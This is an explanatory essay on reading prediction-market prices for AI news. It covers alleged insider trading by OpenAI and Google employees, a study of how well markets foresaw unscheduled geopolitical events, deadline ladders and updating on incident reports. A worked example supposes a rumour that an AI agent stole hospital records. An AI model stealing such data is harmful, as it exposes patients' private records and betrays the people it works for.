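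OpenAI later confirmed that an employee had used its confidential information to trade on Polymarket and other sites, and it fired the person, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The report also mentions 77 suspicious positions related to OpenAI events in 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) also lists several OpenAI launches among episodes of suspected informed trading.

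Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo faces criminal charges over bets on Google-related contracts. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he looked up confidential search data, risked about $2.75 million on the contracts between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million in profit. On the question of the year's most searched person, he allegedly bet on the musician d4vd when the price was near zero, and against Donald Trump and Pope Leo XIV when traders thought them likely winners, according to Fortune's (2026) description of the complaint. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

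If the allegations are true, the scheme worked because the price stayed wrong while he bought. An insider who wants a large profit has a reason to buy slowly, so a stable price does not mean that nobody knows the answer.

Suspicious trades can also be innocent. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, examined an account whose winning Senate bets the New York Times had questioned, and found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations. Lucky bettors can also look well informed when only winning accounts are examined. If 1,000 new accounts each make one uninformed bet at a correct price of 10 cents, about 100 of them will receive ten times their stake.

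### Events that nobody scheduled

Companies choose their release dates but not when an accident or a security breach becomes public. No large study covers prices before AI incidents. The closest evidence concerns wars and diplomacy and comes from *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), which used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026.

The researchers selected 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as military strikes, ceasefires and talks, from 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. They dated each event by the first web report that met the contract's rules. An AI agent searched for that report twice, and a third time if the answers disagreed, and the researchers dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours. For each remaining event, they took the most heavily traded contract that the event had settled as "yes" and counted the event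 as predicted if the price was at least 50 cents. For comparison, they did the same with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks.

| Before the first report | Geopolitical events predicted | Rate decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 98% |
| 1 day | 56% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 64% | |
| 1 minute | 78% | |

This measure is called recall, the share of actual events that the prices flagged. It makes the markets look much worse than the accuracy figures that platforms advertise. On Polymarket, 74% of yes-or-no markets end in "no", so someone who always predicted "no" would be right 74% of the time without ever flagging an event.

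Recall varied with the kind of event. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. Officials usually announce talks in advance, while a surprise attack depends on secrecy. Contracts with more trading did not appear to give earlier warning.

Prices can be accurate even when recall is low. If 100 crises each have a 30% chance of leading to a strike tomorrow, and every contract correctly costs 30 cents, about 30 strikes will follow and recall will be zero. The 56% therefore measures how much warning readers got, not how well traders used their evidence. The rise during the last six hours is also hard to interpret, because it could come from leaks or insiders, or, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, from public reports that the searches missed.

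The study may even overstate how much warning readers would generally get. For 76 of the 208 events, the contract opened less than a week before the event, and the sample excludes events that had no contract. That exclusion probably matters more for AI incidents, because somebody has to imagine an incident before listing a contract on it.

### Whether and when

Traders had largely expected the American strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, but not on that date. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March 63 cents and the one for 31 December 75 cents. Such a set of contracts on the same question is a ladder of deadlines. Dividing an earlier price by the last one gives the chance of that deadline if the event happens at all:

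20/75 = 27%.

Traders gave a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it did, a 27% chance that it would come within the week. By the day before the strike, the 28 February contract had fallen to 7 cents.

Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of information separately in 282 ladders, with one reading per ladder per day. They scored each reading by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what later happened. For an event that happened, this splits into

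log P = log (chance that it happens) + log (chance of that date, if it happens).

Prices predicted whether an event would happen better than the usual frequency of such events did, by 0.25 bits per reading. They predicted when it would happen only 0.04 bits better than a forecast that spread the same total chance evenly over the remaining days. About one eighth of the information in prices therefore concerned timing, and the timing gain is too uncertain to rule out zero. Almost all of that gain came on days when traders already thought the event more likely than not.

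The implied dates were inaccurate. For each of 50 events with a suitable ladder of deadlines, the implied date was the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more one day before the event. Eight events had no such deadline. For the other 42, the implied date was typically 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the event in only 11 cases.

A few large accounts made money from timing more often than luck would explain. But across hundreds of ladders, adding the recent purchases of new, large and skilled accounts to prices did not help predict events. Prices alone ranked a day shortly before an event above an ordinary day 93.5% of the time, and adding those purchases lowered this to 92.3%. Individual cases can still look damning, such as the six new accounts that reportedly made $1.2 million on the Iran strike.

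### How to read a ladder, and how often it is wrong

Suppose a ladder of contracts covers when a company will disclose a serious breach of its AI systems. The contract with a deadline in 3 days costs 5 cents, and the one with a deadline in 31 days costs 60 cents. A reader who wants to know about the next week might look at the 31-day contract, because the 3-day one ends too soon, and see 60%.

Most of that 60% belongs to later weeks. Fan and colleagues assume that between two deadlines, an event that has not happened yet is equally likely on each day. The chance that nothing happens by day 3 is 95%, and by day 31 it is 40%. Day 7 is 4 days into the 28-day gap, so the chance that nothing happens by then is

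0.95 × (0.40/0.95)^(4/28) = 0.84.

The chance of a disclosure within a week is therefore 16%.

They tested both readings as warnings that an event would come within seven days, sounding an alarm whenever the figure reached 50%:

| Reading | Share of event days caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% |

Only 494 of the 12,573 daily readings came within a week before an event. On these figures, the single contract gave about 890 alarms, about 680 of them false, while the whole ladder gave about 210, with 115 false. The single contract caught more events only because it gave far more alarms. With both alarms set to catch half of the event days, 26.5% of the ladder's alarms were right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's.

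If the ladder's probabilities were calibrated, alarms at 50% or more should be right more than half the time. They were right 44.5% of the time, perhaps because traders expected events too soon or because the equal-chance assumption puts too much of the risk in the first days. The shortfall could also be chance, because the ladders cover only 45 separate conflicts. The false-alarm rate for AI contracts is unknown. Ladders on model releases may do better, because companies leave more traces when planning a launch than generals do when planning a strike.

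### How AI news differs from goals, votes and statistics

AI results usually come from the company that sells the model, on a day that it chooses, whereas a referee awards a goal, election officials publish a count, and a statistics office releases its figure at a set minute. OpenAI arranged for former medallists to grade its olympiad answers, while the contest's own coordinators graded Google's. Both scores were gold, but on the Saturday only OpenAI's score was out, and traders had to decide how far to trust it.

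The meaning of an AI result can also change after the headline. The public model that solved five olympiad problems looked like a winner until a trader read the footnote about hints. Vote totals change too, but election traders know roughly how many ballots remain to be counted, while traders on AI results don't know how many caveats are still to come.

AI contracts are often worded less exactly than "wins the match". The contracts on GPT-5's release date, for example, covered a product with that name or one "recognized as a successor to GPT-4". AI contracts also have few traders. Polymarket's contract on the best model of August 2026 had drawn $23,063 at one reading, whereas bettors on Betfair traded an average of £1.8 million on each football match that Gauriot and Page studied. Thin markets tend to respond less fully even to news as easy to value as a basket in a basketball game.

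An investigation into an AI incident can last for months and finish without a clear answer, whereas a sports match or vote count has a definite end. Traders' money stays locked up in the meantime, and researchers have few finished cases from which to estimate a benchmark.

A computer-checked mathematical proof is the main exception. Software such as Lean verifies every step, so readers don't have to trust the author. Once they have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem, the mathematics is no longer in doubt, and the contract should go to about a dollar at once. A slow climb would mean that traders were underreacting or that the rules required something more, such as publication in a journal.

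### A first report of an incident

The first report of an incident settles much less. Suppose a contract pays if a rumour that an AI agent stole hospital records turns out to be true, and it trades at 20 cents. A news site then reports the theft. Such a report is four times as likely if the theft is real as if it is not, so the new odds are

(20/80) × 4 = 1,

and the correct price is 50 cents.

If the price goes only to 35 cents, traders have underreacted, treating the report as only about twice as likely if the theft were real than if it weren't. The price should then rise by another 15 cents on average. If it goes to 70 cents, they have overreacted, treating the report as more than nine times as likely, and the price should fall by 20 cents on average. People in the card experiments gave strong evidence too little weight, and their typical mistake would take the price to about 44 cents.

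All of these judgements assume that the report is four times as likely if the theft is real as if it is not. If the site prints every rumour it hears, the report may be only twice as likely. The correct price is then 33 cents, and 35 is nearly right. If the site has copies of the stolen files, 70 may be right. Readers cannot tell from the price which case applies, so they need a separate estimate of the report's reliability.

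The reader can start with the site's record, but has to compare how likely the site is to report a true rumour with how likely it is to report a false one. The share of its stories that turn out to be true also depends on how common true rumours are. If one in five rumours like this one is true, a site that is four times as likely to report a true rumour as a false one will be right only half the time.

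Traders should weigh later news just as carefully. If a second site only repeats the first, the correct price stays at 50 cents. If it has independent evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the price to 80 cents. If the company instead denies the theft, and companies deny all false reports but only half of true ones, the correct price falls from 50 cents to 33. On a chart, this fall looks just like the reversal of an overreaction, although traders made no mistake.

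A contract may also pay only if the company confirms the theft by the end of the month. If the theft has a 50% chance of being real, and companies confirm 60% of real incidents that fast, a $1 contract is worth only 30 cents.

### Rules for reading these prices

1. Read what triggers the payout before reading the price. After two companies had reached gold-medal scores, Polymarket's olympiad contract still cost a tenth of a cent.

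2. Write down what the news is worth before looking at the price. In simulations of Manifold, traders who took the price as their best estimate never corrected a random push, and a reader who does the same cannot recognise an error.

3. Add up outcomes that amount to the same thing. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, the favourite in 2026 stood at only 53%, which looks like an open race. The runner-up, at 45%, was the same Claude model on a different setting, so traders were almost sure which model would win.

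4. To judge whether something will happen soon, use the whole ladder, and still expect many false alarms. More than half of the ladder's alarms about conflicts were wrong at the 50% threshold.

5. Do not treat a low price as an all-clear. Half of the military strikes in Fan and colleagues' sample cost 32 cents or less the day before, and an incident that nobody has imagined has no price at all.

6. Check how much people have traded since the news. Orrery's *The market moved* announced a change in the 2026 olympiad contract, at 57 cents, and suggested that traders might be acting on new information. The change was 0.0 points, on $60.08 of trading.

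7. Let an unexplained jump raise your estimate a little. It may come from an employee who knows the launch date, but purchases by new and large accounts did not improve forecasts of conflicts, and Abrams found other explanations for bets that had looked suspicious.

8. Look again later, and ask what else has happened in the meantime. Traders on Betfair corrected most errors after a goal within minutes, while three-quarters of a random push on Manifold remained after a week. An AI contract with few traders may behave more like Manifold, so a price that has stayed put for an hour has not yet passed much of a test.
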